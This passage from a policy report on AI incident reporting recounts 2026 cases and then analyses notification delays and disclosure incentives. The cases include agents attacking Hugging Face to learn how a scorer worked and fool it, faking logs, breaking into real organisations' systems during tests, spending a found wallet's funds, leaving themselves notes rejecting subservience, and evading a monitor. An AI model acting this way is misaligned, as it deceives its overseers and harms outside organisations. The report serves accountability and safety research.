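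METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's report describes the agents' actions as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. METR gives a more troubling explanation, that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. METR found that the agents had faked their logs in only about 7% of the transcripts, always as small experiments that were easy to spot.

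A developer that thought the agents were looking for an answer key would hide the answers better. METR's finding suggests that developers should also check whether their agents are studying the scorer and tampering with their own logs.

METR got better evidence by pressing OpenAI for it. OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, some of which were also in the first set. METR also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, whom it described as forthcoming. But it could not run the main model or search OpenAI's systems directly. There was also so much material that METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately false.

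OpenAI could redact any non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed it to publish thirty of them word for word. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. In a footnote, METR said it worried that the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It acknowledged that this worry had affected its judgment in drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

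The investigation left open a large question about OpenAI's management, which METR had agreed not to examine. Staff had seen agents using an improvised message board in May and June and had found a serious compromise on 5 July, yet the tests were running again two days later. OpenAI has described the fixes it made in between and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. GovAI concluded from this case that voluntary investigations with a limited scope leave important questions unanswered.

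### What companies publish about themselves

Outsiders sometimes report an incident before the developer does. In September, researchers documented how OpenAI's agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. The activity went back to mid-May, and Reuters reported that OpenAI had known for weeks. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the behaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared" already. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI treated the Hugging Face breach as a security incident but the wiki activity as another example of misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

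The embarrassment led OpenAI to publish a voluntary framework for disclosing misalignment later that month, along with six cases (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In one, a model had left itself notes 27 times saying that it should feel no obligation to be subservient. By mid-October, OpenAI's page listed 19 cases (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*), including one in which a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Such incidents are uncomfortable for a company to admit, but other developers can now test their own models for the same behavior.

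Still, OpenAI decides which cases to publish and how much to say about each. Most of the 19 cases date from May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later. It counted the notes about subservience but said only that another model had written notes about concealing mistakes "many" times. Outsiders cannot tell whether a behaviour is becoming more common without consistent counts and the number of runs OpenAI checked. In one case, which OpenAI rated as critical, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, but OpenAI did not name the website.

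Anthropic's disclosures show how easily a company can miss incidents in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests, and encourages other developers to search for similar ones. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling material for an outside investigation by METR, it found transcripts that the scan had missed, which revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for the investigation had improved Anthropic's own search before METR published anything.

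Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet and the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models were reckless and tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, 15 systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Anthropic said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs.

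Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself and for publishing the full Mythos 5 transcript, which lets others check its analysis. But anyone who relied on the July version was misinformed for more than a month. Anthropic has also given METR wide access to investigate all four incidents, including transcripts from other periods and staff who are allowed to share confidential information. This access is broader than what OpenAI allowed in July and August.

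The independence of an outside review depends on its terms. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the review this autumn, although it removed nothing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Neither review concerned a particular incident, but a company could use the same powers to remove the most important evidence from an incident investigation.

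### Reports from users and researchers

Anyone can submit a news article or another public account of an incident to the AI Incident Database, which is run by a nonprofit called the Responsible AI Collaborative. Editors group the accounts of each event into one entry. The database and the OECD's monitor draw mainly on the press, so they probably contain only a small fraction of all incidents, as *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) pointed out. Reporters are more likely to cover an incident that involves a famous company, a dramatic failure or a victim who is willing to talk. They may never hear about a model that wrongly rejects loan applicants one at a time.

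An entry in the OECD's monitor can still help someone recognise a problem. In July, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) recorded complaints from several developers that the model had deleted their files and databases without permission. A programmer who had just lost a database could learn that others had reported the same problem. But an AI system wrote the entry's summary from a news article, and a summary of complaints can't establish how often the model deletes files or why.

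Using companies' own publications instead of news articles creates a different bias. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards for its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. The difference probably reflects how much each company publishes more than how badly its models behave, so ranking developers by these numbers would penalize the most open one.

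Researchers who find a flaw before it causes harm need somewhere to report it, and may break a developer's terms of service by looking for it. Longpre and colleagues' *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes adapting the way security researchers report software bugs to AI. Researchers would use a standard flaw report and follow agreed rules for testing. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws, not only security bugs, and promise not to take legal action against people who tested in good faith. A shared coordination system would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others.

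Croxton and colleagues proposed that Congress spend $10 million to $25 million a year on a voluntary AI Incident Reporting Hub at NIST. The hub would be a single federal place for companies, researchers and members of the public to report harm, near misses and dangerous capabilities. They could hide their identity from everyone except the hub's staff, and employees would be protected from retaliation. Contributors who let the hub share redacted versions of their reports would get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. The public would see a less detailed version.

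The hub would collect incidents that never make the news, although a voluntary system would still miss whatever companies and victims chose not to report. Croxton and colleagues chose NIST partly because it doesn't enforce regulations and has good relations with industry. That argument was stronger in 2024, before NIST's AI center stopped publishing its model evaluations. Congress would now need to require the hub to publish rather than leave the decision to officials.

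### Open models and agents

Most of this evidence comes from a few large developers, because they have the logs and face the most scrutiny. In October, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026), a response to New York's RAISE Act, argued that focusing so narrowly on them will miss growing risks. Matias and Zhang were more worried by a June demonstration than by the breakouts at frontier developers. In it, University of Toronto researchers showed that AI models anyone can download and run could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads between devices.

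Matias and Zhang object to laws that use the amount of computing power spent on training a model to decide who must report. A smaller model can do more damage than a frontier one if it has access to a company's bank account and nobody is watching it. They would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and which tools it controls. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, many of them for finance and business.

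They also want reporting to cover everyone in the AI supply chain. If an accountancy firm runs an agent built on an open model on its own server, and the agent pays a supplier twice, the model's developer may never find out. Only the firm, the company that sold it the agent software and perhaps the supplier would know what happened. A law that covers only frontier developers would not require any of them to report it.

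This argument is right about where the evidence is, but it would be hard to turn into a legal duty. Officials can at least estimate the computing power behind a model, whereas "autonomy" has no agreed unit, and a small business may not know which model its software uses. Matias and Zhang recognise part of the difficulty and call for standards for reports and for analysis after an incident, systems that make reporting easier, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. A sensible start might be to require sellers of agent software to keep logs and provide a button for reporting problems, and to reserve mandatory reports for serious harm.

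Matias and Zhang's warning about investigators also applies to large developers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, can encourage the model to mislead testers and investigators, and Matias and Zhang say scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Both METR and Anthropic have encountered this problem. Anthropic found that one of its new monitoring systems would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the model's targets as simulated.

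### Errors, attackers and candour

Public reports can be wrong, and false accusations spread faster than corrections. Hugging Face's first disclosure suggested that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open one, but most of the agents were running on an unreleased model in OpenAI's own tests. The mistake did little damage because Hugging Face made clear that it was guessing and accused nobody. A public database could also limit the damage from errors by marking each claim as alleged, confirmed or disputed, inviting the company named to respond, and keeping earlier versions visible.

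Attackers also read incident reports, and a detailed account of an unrepaired flaw could cause the next incident, which is a reason to delay some details. Hugging Face disclosed the attack after it had closed the route the agents used, and OpenAI privately told the maker of the software store about the flaws its agents had exploited. In most cases a company can promptly say who was affected, when, and whose system was responsible, then publish the technical explanation after the repair. If part of the explanation must stay secret permanently, METR's practice of stating whether redactions affected its conclusions is a useful minimum.

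The objection about candour is harder to answer. Engineers may speak less freely if they expect to be quoted in a newspaper, and METR's footnote shows that even investigators feel that pressure. Under a voluntary system, a developer that invites outsiders in takes a risk that a more secretive competitor avoids. Requiring investigations of the worst incidents would remove that disadvantage, but it wouldn't by itself make employees who fear publicity speak freely.

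### An accident-investigation board

Aviation has an institution designed for this problem, the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence after a crash but can't fine anyone. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, which regulators and companies may reject. The manufacturer's engineers help establish the facts but take no part in the board's analysis. To encourage cooperation, US law bars people from using the board's own reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

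An AI board with similar powers could have asked why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. It could have interviewed the on-call staff, ordered OpenAI to preserve its records, and compared them with Hugging Face's. OpenAI could have asked the board to leave trade secrets out of its report but would not have made the final decision. The board could also have checked a year later whether OpenAI and other developers had made the changes it recommended.

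Air crash investigators can examine wreckage that doesn't belong solely to the manufacturer, but most of the evidence in an AI incident may be on the developer's computers. METR needed OpenAI's models and unusually generous usage limits to review that evidence in six days. A board would need its own computing power and, to help with the analysis, a model from a developer not involved in the incident. It would also have to compete with AI companies for a small pool of qualified people. It could manage only a few investigations a year, so it should choose cases in which someone died, an agent entered an outsider's systems, or several safeguards failed at once.

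Its members would need fixed terms and the right to publish without White House approval, given what has happened to CAISI. Congress would have to provide both. Developers could improve their voluntary investigations sooner by letting investigators choose the questions, examine management's decisions and publish without a company veto.

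## Whether sharing speeds up the response to harm

Sharing information saves time only if the delay came from people not being told, and if they can do something useful once they know. Supporters of all four positions assume that it saves time. Four incidents from 2026 have enough public dates to show where much of the time went. The best evidence on what happens after a warning arrives comes from website security, where researchers have run controlled experiments since 2011.

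### Four incidents, counted in days

The table splits each delay into detection lag (from event to discovery), notification lag (from discovery until those who need to know have heard) and response lag (from notification to containment). It gives ranges where dates are approximate.

| Incident in 2026 | Detection lag | Notification lag | Response lag | Would earlier notice have changed the outcome? |
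|---|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 19 June | Up to 54 days | At least 30 days | 3 days or more | It could not have kept the agent out, but the agency could have closed the flaw about a month sooner |
| Google's Gemini enters three companies' systems, May | About 51–91 days until Google heard | Google gave no date for telling the companies; the public waited a further 7–8 weeks | None for the intrusion itself, because the model stopped | Probably not, though the companies could have changed exposed passwords sooner |
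| An Anthropic model sends police a false murder tip, 18 July | About 65–74 days | About 7–16 days | None, because the tip was already marked as spam | No |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, one in May and 19 in August | 130–160 days for the May filing and 38–68 for the August ones, including notification | Included in the previous column | None, because the department processed no application | Not for the department, but discovery in May might have prevented the other 19 |

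### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case has the fullest record, because in November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges them into a timeline in Australian time. Early on 19 June (still 18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it hacked into the statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data.

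OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, while searching billions of past training and test runs. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed Services Australia's address for security tips from the public. Staff opened the email almost 36 hours later, when they did their daily check of that inbox. So roughly 29 of the 30 days of notification lag passed before OpenAI sent the email.

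The agency then also took time to act. Its security team began checking the report on 14 September, after a weekend had passed, and confirmed the flaw on the 15th. Repairs were under way by the 14th. OpenAI's email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Services Australia first contacted the company for details on 22 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which relays reporting by *The Guardian*. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

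An earlier email, in mid-August, could not have recovered the data, because the agent had long since finished. OpenAI told the agency that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed files and created a small test file. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or of continuing access. But an earlier email would have alerted the server's owner to a flaw that let anyone run instructions on the server without a password. OpenAI knew about the flaw for a month while the owner did not, though there is no sign that anybody else used it in that time.

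OpenAI accepted in its 28 September apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), that it should have handled its response better. Wanting to finish its investigation first was a poor reason to wait, because Services Australia owned the broken server and could start repairs without knowing why the agent had misbehaved.

### Gemini and the three companies

The Gemini break-ins happened in a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers. The model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company, but that company shared its name with a real one, and someone had left internet access on by mistake. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Gemini got into one system by guessing passwords and into the other two with credentials it found in a public repository.

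Irregular says it notified the relevant developers in late July. Google publicly confirmed the incidents on 18 September. According to Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said that it had made sure the three companies knew, that the model stopped once it determined the systems were real, and that the companies suffered no damage. The claim of no damage is Google's own assessment, but it fits with the model having stopped.

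If Google first heard in late July, the longest delay in the case was probably the one before it knew anything. Faster notice after that would have helped the companies only to a limited extent. One had a guessable password and two had publicly exposed credentials, and criminals could have found these as easily as Gemini did.

The case is more relevant to prevention. Irregular told Axios that the same security issues had led to similar incidents with other developers' models. Someone who noticed the first break-in and called Irregular could therefore have protected the targets of several companies' models. It may not have been clear whose job it was to notice and report a break-in. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on testing procedures and safeguards.

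### The false tip and the visa forms

The Philadelphia case began with a routine exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. On 18 July it reached a police website about unsolved murders and filled in a form suggesting it might have information about one of them. Anthropic discovered this in late September, as Hoefer reported, and told the police on 7 October. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that nobody had forwarded it to them.

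The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report the tip. It is fair to criticise the total delay of 81 days, but for at least 65 of those days Anthropic did not know there was anything to report, so the criticism applies mostly to its monitoring. The good outcome was also partly luck. If the tip had reached a detective, police might have spent days on an invented lead in a real murder, and a phone call from Anthropic on the first day would have spared them that work.

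The visa applications caused no more damage than the tip, since the State Department processed none of them. They are more worrying, though, because the model filed one in May and another 19 in August. If someone had noticed the first and corrected the test, the model might not have filed the rest. Anthropic told the department on 8 October, but the known dates don't show when it discovered the filings, so it is unclear how much of the delay was in discovering them and how much was in reporting them.

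Anthropic could contain both problems without the agencies' help. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for internal evaluations, which stops a model from submitting real forms during those tests whether or not the forms' owners know about the problem. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of these and similar cases as "minimal" and says the company notified each government agency involved. The notice was useful to the agencies mainly because it let them check their own records.

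### How much time faster notice could have saved

One way to estimate roughly what a notification rule could achieve is to assume that both companies had met New York's 72-hour deadline, which takes effect in January. None of these incidents would clearly have qualified under that law.

OpenAI would have emailed Services Australia by 15 August, and the agency would have read the email about a day later. The time from break-in to notice would have fallen by 31%, from 84 days to about 58. In Philadelphia, a three-day notice would have cut the 81 days by between 4 and 13 days, or 5% to 16%. Both reductions would have been useful, but most of the delay would have remained.

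Sharing can still speed up detection indirectly. Hugging Face's public disclosure of its breach helped OpenAI trace the breach to OpenAI's own agents. While reviewing older activity afterward, OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, 27 days after Hugging Face published. The disclosure therefore seems to have helped uncover another incident, but OpenAI might eventually have run the same search without it, so nobody can say how many days it saved.

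The affected organisations also had evidence all along. Services Australia's server had carried out the agent's instructions, the police website had stored the tip, and the State Department had the forms, but none of them recognised that an AI agent was involved. Victims can sometimes act before the AI's developer does. Hugging Face had contained its break-in and alerted the FBI well before OpenAI noticed, according to people quoted in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*.

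Developers could help website owners recognize test agents by publishing the internet addresses the agents use and having each agent identify itself to the sites it visits. A website owner who received 19 strange form submissions from a published Anthropic address would know to call Anthropic. Developers would have to share this information before an incident, and it would not help identify an agent that had escaped and was working through someone else's computer.

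### Experiments with hijacked websites

Website security provides better evidence than case histories, which can't show what would have happened without a warning. Criminals hijack thousands of ordinary sites to spread malware (malicious software), and outsiders can check remotely when each site is clean again.

In a small experiment published in 2012 as *Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?*, Marie Vasek and Tyler Moore tested whether reporting malware speeds up its removal. They took about 160 infected web addresses that members of the public had reported in late 2011 to StopBadware, a nonprofit that fought malware, and assigned them to three groups. They sent no notice for the first group, a short notice with minimal information about the malware for the second, and a notice with details of the compromise for the third. They sent the notices to those who could act, such as site owners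 and hosting companies, and then tracked whether the malware disappeared.

| Share of sites clean | No notice | Detailed notice | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 day | 13% | 32% | 19 percentage points |
| After 16 days | 45% | 62% | 17 percentage points |

Nearly all the benefit came on the first day. Over the next 15 days, another 32 in every 100 sites became clean without a notice and another 30 with one. So a detailed warning prompted some owners to act at once, and the rest did no better than owners who received no notice. The short notice had almost no effect, and a second notice from another source added nothing.

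The study had only about 160 addresses in three groups, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The large gap on the first day is harder to attribute to chance than the gap after 16 days. The comparison group is the most valuable part of the design. Without it, the 62% clean-up rate would have made the notices look much more effective than they were, because 45% of sites recovered without one.

In a much larger 2016 study, *Remedying Web Hijacking*, Frank Li, Grant Ho and colleagues followed 760,935 hijackings that Google identified between July 2014 and June 2015. Google could warn visitors in their browser, label the site in search results or, if the owner had registered with its service for webmasters, message the owner directly. Direct messages were associated with a relative increase of more than 50% in the likelihood of clean-up (an increase from 40 to 60 sites in every 100 would be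 50%) and with infections at least 62% shorter.

The study was observational. Owners who had registered with Google's service were probably more attentive than those who hadn't, and might have found the problem sooner even without a message. The study is therefore more reliable as evidence that direct contact with owners is associated with faster repair than as a measure of how much time the messages saved.

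Li, Ho and colleagues also found that about 80% of owners who asked Google to review their site had removed the visible problem on the first try. But more than 12% of sites were hacked again within 30 days, because many owners had cleaned up the damage without fixing the security flaw that let the attackers in.

### Detail, contact and trust

Later studies broadly confirm that detailed notices help, but they also show how easily a notice can fail.

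The biggest obstacle is reaching the right person. *Hey, You Have a Problem*, a 2016 study by Ben Stock, Giancarlo Pellegrino and colleagues, covered more than 44,000 vulnerable websites. The researchers sent 35,832 reports, and only 2,064 (5.8%) demonstrably reached anyone. Owners who read a report made the repair about 40% of the time, which works out to roughly 2 repairs per 100 reports. Warned sites did only marginally better than the comparison group.

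Another 2016 experiment by Frank Li and a different group, *You've Got Vulnerability*, compared ways of warning thousands of network operators about security flaws. The researchers contacted some operators directly and others through national computer emergency teams, the government or quasi-government bodies that coordinate such warnings. Writing directly to operators with full details in the message worked best, but even then most recipients did nothing, and reminders did not help.

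That result counts against sending every AI warning through a central agency. It does not rule out using a coordinator for secret or complicated threats, where the affected companies may be unknown. But if a developer already knows whose server its agent entered, it should contact the owner directly and copy in the agency.

Trust in the sender does not consistently speed up the response. In *Understanding the Role of Sender Reputation in Abuse Reporting and Cleanup* (2016), Orçun Çetin, Mohammad Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues, again including Moore, randomly varied whether notices to infected websites came from an individual, a university or an established anti-malware organisation. The better-known senders did no better than the individual. Detailed reports again led to faster clean-up, which makes this study the closest thing to a replication of the 2012 result.

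*Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, a 2021 experiment by Max Maass and colleagues, found that sender, medium and message together had a much stronger effect. It covered 4,754 websites with a privacy fault that could put their owners in breach of data protection law. Of the owners who received a warning, 56.6% fixed the fault, against 9.2% of those who received nothing. The rate was highest, at 76.3%, among owners who received a letter from a legal research group describing the fault as a compliance problem. It was 33.9% among those who received an email from computer scientists describing it as a privacy problem. A letter about the law may frighten people more than an email about privacy, so the gap can't all be attributed to trust.

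OpenAI gave Services Australia fairly good detail in its email, explaining how the flaw worked, naming an affected page and describing what the agent had read. But email was a poor way to make contact. Calling the agency's round-the-clock security centre might have avoided most of the delay while the message sat in an inbox, and perhaps the weekend's delay as well.

### From websites to AI

The website studies apply most directly to the victims of a break-in. Services Australia had a faulty web server and, much like the owner of a hijacked site, needed a description of the flaw to reach the right person. The three companies that Gemini entered could have changed their passwords within hours without knowing anything about language models.

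The owner of a hijacked website can delete the malicious code, but a company that deploys an AI model often can't fix the model. If a bank's customer-service model starts revealing account details, only the developer can retrain it, which may take weeks.

| Who receives the warning | What they can do straight away | What they may have to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| The victim of a break-in | Change passwords, repair the server, search its logs | The developer's evidence of what the agent took |
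| A deployer | Switch the feature off, restrict what the model can reach, move to another model | A corrected model |
| The model's developer | Stop the agent, block an account or technique, withdraw a version | Finding the cause and retraining |
| Another developer | Search its own records, check its tests and suppliers | Technical details of the cause |

So a warning to a deployer speeds up containment more than repair, and only if it includes something the deployer can do. In July, developers complained that GPT-5.6 was deleting files and databases without permission. A firm warned to "take away its permission to delete, and back up your database first" could have acted in ten minutes, while one told only that "this model may behave unexpectedly" would have had little idea what to do. The short notices in the 2012 experiment failed, which suggests that this difference is large, although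 nobody has tested it with AI deployers.

Containing harm can also disrupt useful services. A website owner can delete malware without losing anything useful, but a hospital that switches off a faulty diagnostic model may have to make its patients wait for a human to read their scans. Some deployers will reasonably want more evidence before they act, so they will take longer to respond than website owners even if the warning is perfect.

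Someone with control over an affected system can sometimes get better results than a message alone would. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin et al., 2019) reports a randomised trial with 220 internet customers whose home devices carried the Mirai malware. Their provider emailed some customers and confined others to a restricted connection that displayed instructions. Within 14 days, 92% of the confined customers were free of the malware, while the emails made no measurable difference compared with sending nothing.

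A developer that runs its model on its own computers can block a dangerous technique for every customer at once, or suspend a tool before deployers have read a warning about it. It can't do this after publishing a model's weights, because it can't alter or recall copies on other people's machines. Warnings therefore matter most for open models, but the users of those models are also the hardest to reach.

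AI warnings could be more effective because frontier developers and their large customers have security teams and know one another, so a warning should reach a person far more often than 5.8% of the time. But they could also be less effective because outsiders usually can't test whether a company has fixed the way it trains or supervises its agents, whereas they can test whether a website still spreads malware. If a recipient wrongly says it has solved the problem, nobody may find out until the next incident.

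### The present victim and the next one

The website experiments measured whether sharing information helped sites that already had a problem. Supporters of sharing often have a different benefit in mind, preventing the same problem elsewhere. The two benefits should be considered separately because a report can achieve one without the other.

Faster notice would have done little for the people already affected in the four 2026 cases. The agents had finished, the spam label had already taken effect, and the visa forms led to nothing. The exceptions are the Medicare server and the exposed passwords, where faster notice could have helped more. Little can be generalised from these cases, since all four were accidents and the repeated visa filings did little harm. If a criminal uses an AI agent to steal every night, each day's delay in notification can mean another day of theft.

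The case that sharing prevents further harm is stronger. Discovering the first visa application early might have prevented 19 more. Calling Irregular early might have prevented break-ins by several developers' models. In both examples, someone would have had to notice the first event, but the benefit would then have grown with the number of others exposed to the same fault.

Prevention also depends on how many of those others receive the warning and act on it. Suppose 100 companies use a testing tool with the same hidden route to the internet. If a warning reaches only 5.8% of them and 40% of those who read it act, as in the study by Stock and colleagues, about two companies fix the fault. If a sharing body has a current contact at every company and reaches all 100, the same response rate means 40 companies fix it. These figures come from website owners and may be too low for AI companies.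 Still, they suggest that keeping an up-to-date list of contacts could prevent more harm than sending the warning a day sooner.

Warning people quickly may also conflict with giving them complete information. A victim needs to hear at once, even if the developer knows only which server its agent entered and when. Other companies need to know enough about the cause to tell whether their own systems have the same fault, and that can take longer to establish. The sensible course is to tell the victim what is known on the first day and warn other companies in stages afterwards. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not separate the two, which delayed the notice to the victim even though it was ready.

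### Data that would settle the question

Better timestamps would be an easy first step. Each incident record should show when the event happened, when it was discovered, when the first message went to an affected party, when someone able to act read that message, and when the incident was contained. It should also show when other companies were warned and when they changed something because of the warning. For instance, the date when Anthropic discovered the visa filings is not known, so it is unclear whether a reporting deadline could have helped.

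Researchers can't tell from timestamps alone how a warning affected recovery. Developers are likely to notify the worst-affected companies first, and those companies will take longest to recover, so a simple comparison of recovery times could make warnings look harmful. Researchers would need to compare companies that were warned directly with companies that weren't but had the same fault and similar damage.

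It would be wrong to withhold an urgent warning for the sake of an experiment, but a sharing body could randomly vary how it sends routine warnings when nobody yet knows which method works best. It might send half the recipients a one-page summary and the other half the full technical details, or email half and phone the rest. For minor faults, if the body can't contact everyone on the same day, it could draw lots for the order. The companies still waiting would serve as a comparison group for a few days, and everyone would get the warning.

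By standard estimates, a study would need about 130 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one Vasek and Moore found after 16 days (45% against 62%). Detecting their first-day difference would take about 70 in each group. None of the four incidents involved nearly that many organisations, but a flaw in a popular agent tool could easily affect several hundred. CISA or an ISAC could write the plan for such a study now and run it when the next widespread flaw appears.

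The study should also measure detection. It should record how many other companies search their records after a warning about one incident, how many find something, and how old those findings are. If most are months old, companies would gain more from better monitoring than from a shorter deadline for reports. If companies that receive warnings regularly find intrusions within days, while similar companies outside the exchange take weeks, researchers could credit sharing with shortening the delay in detection, which accounted for most of the lost time in Canberra and Philadelphia.

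## Whether legal duties or legal protection bring better reports

Faster channels help only if a company decides to report. In the four 2026 cases, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all eventually told someone, although no American law clearly required them to. Supporters of mandatory reporting want to penalize companies that stay silent, while supporters of legal protection want to reduce the legal risk of disclosure. Other industries have tried both approaches for decades, with mixed results.

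### The company's choice

A simple model shows how the two approaches interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Suppose a company discovers an incident that nobody outside it knows about. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- L, the liability that disclosure brings, counting fines, damages and lost business;
- P, the extra penalty if the company hides the incident and someone finds out;
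- q, the chance that someone does find out;
- s, the share of the liability that the law waives for companies that report;
- B, the value of the help a company receives in return for reporting, such as technical assistance.

A company that reports pays whatever liability the law does not waive, less the value of the help. A company that stays silent pays nothing unless it is caught, and then it pays the full liability plus the penalty. So it reports if

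(1 − s)L − B < q(L + P)

The table uses L = 10 and B = 1 throughout.

| Policy | q | s | P | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak detection, no waiver | 0.3 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 4.5 | Hides |
| Large waiver | 0.3 | 0.6 | 5 | 3 | 4.5 | Reports |
| Strong detection | 0.7 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 10.5 | Reports |
| Double the penalty | 0.3 | 0 | 10 | 9 | 6 | Hides |
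| Small waiver, moderate detection | 0.45 | 0.3 | 5 | 6 | 6.75 | Reports |

Doubling the penalty does not change the company's decision here because the company expects to get away with hiding the incident. The penalty would have to exceed 20, twice the liability, before the company would report. In the last row, neither the waiver nor the better detection would be enough alone. Reporting would cost 6 and hiding 4.5 with only the waiver, while reporting would cost 9 and hiding 6.75 with only the better detection.

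In the model, a small fine also gives a company little reason to report. Without a waiver or any help, a company reports only if q is greater than L/(L + P). If disclosure would cost it $100 million and the fine for not reporting is $1 million, California's maximum, it reports only if the chance of discovery exceeds 99%. With a fine of $300 million, roughly what the EU could impose on a company with €10 billion in turnover, that threshold falls to 25%.

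The model leaves out some of how real companies behave. Some managers will report because they think it is right, and some employees will leak. The company also has some control over q, because it decides what to record. And the model treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, when a company can meet a legal duty with a short, vague report.

### Aviation's waiver

The best-known protected system is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA traces it to a crash on 1 December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no one told TWA's pilots about the danger.

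The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, began collecting reports of near misses in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA took over within a year. NASA has no power to punish anyone. It removes names from each report and sends the reporter a dated receipt.

The FAA promises not to use these reports in enforcement, except reports of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation from another source, the pilot can produce the receipt and avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. Its Advisory Circular 00-46 sets conditions for this waiver:

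- the pilot sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

In the model, s is 0 for an accident but close to 1 for an honest mistake that hurt nobody, so reporting such a mistake is worthwhile even if the chance of being caught is tiny.

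The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's comparison of reporting in nine American industries. That is an average of more than 40,000 a year. Some of the reports contained information that no other source had.

The reports can't show how common a problem is, because pilots choose whether to file. Reports of near-collisions might rise because there are more near-collisions or because pilots are more worried about them. The waiver also protects a pilot's licence but not an airline's profits. A pilot who admits to misreading an altitude has little to lose once the threat of suspension is gone. An AI developer that admits its agent broke into a hospital's network still has to answer to the hospital's lawyers, its own customers and perhaps its investors. Protection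 for the engineer who noticed the break-in would be closer to what pilots get, but waiving the company's fines wouldn't stop that engineer from being sacked.

### Where protection was not enough

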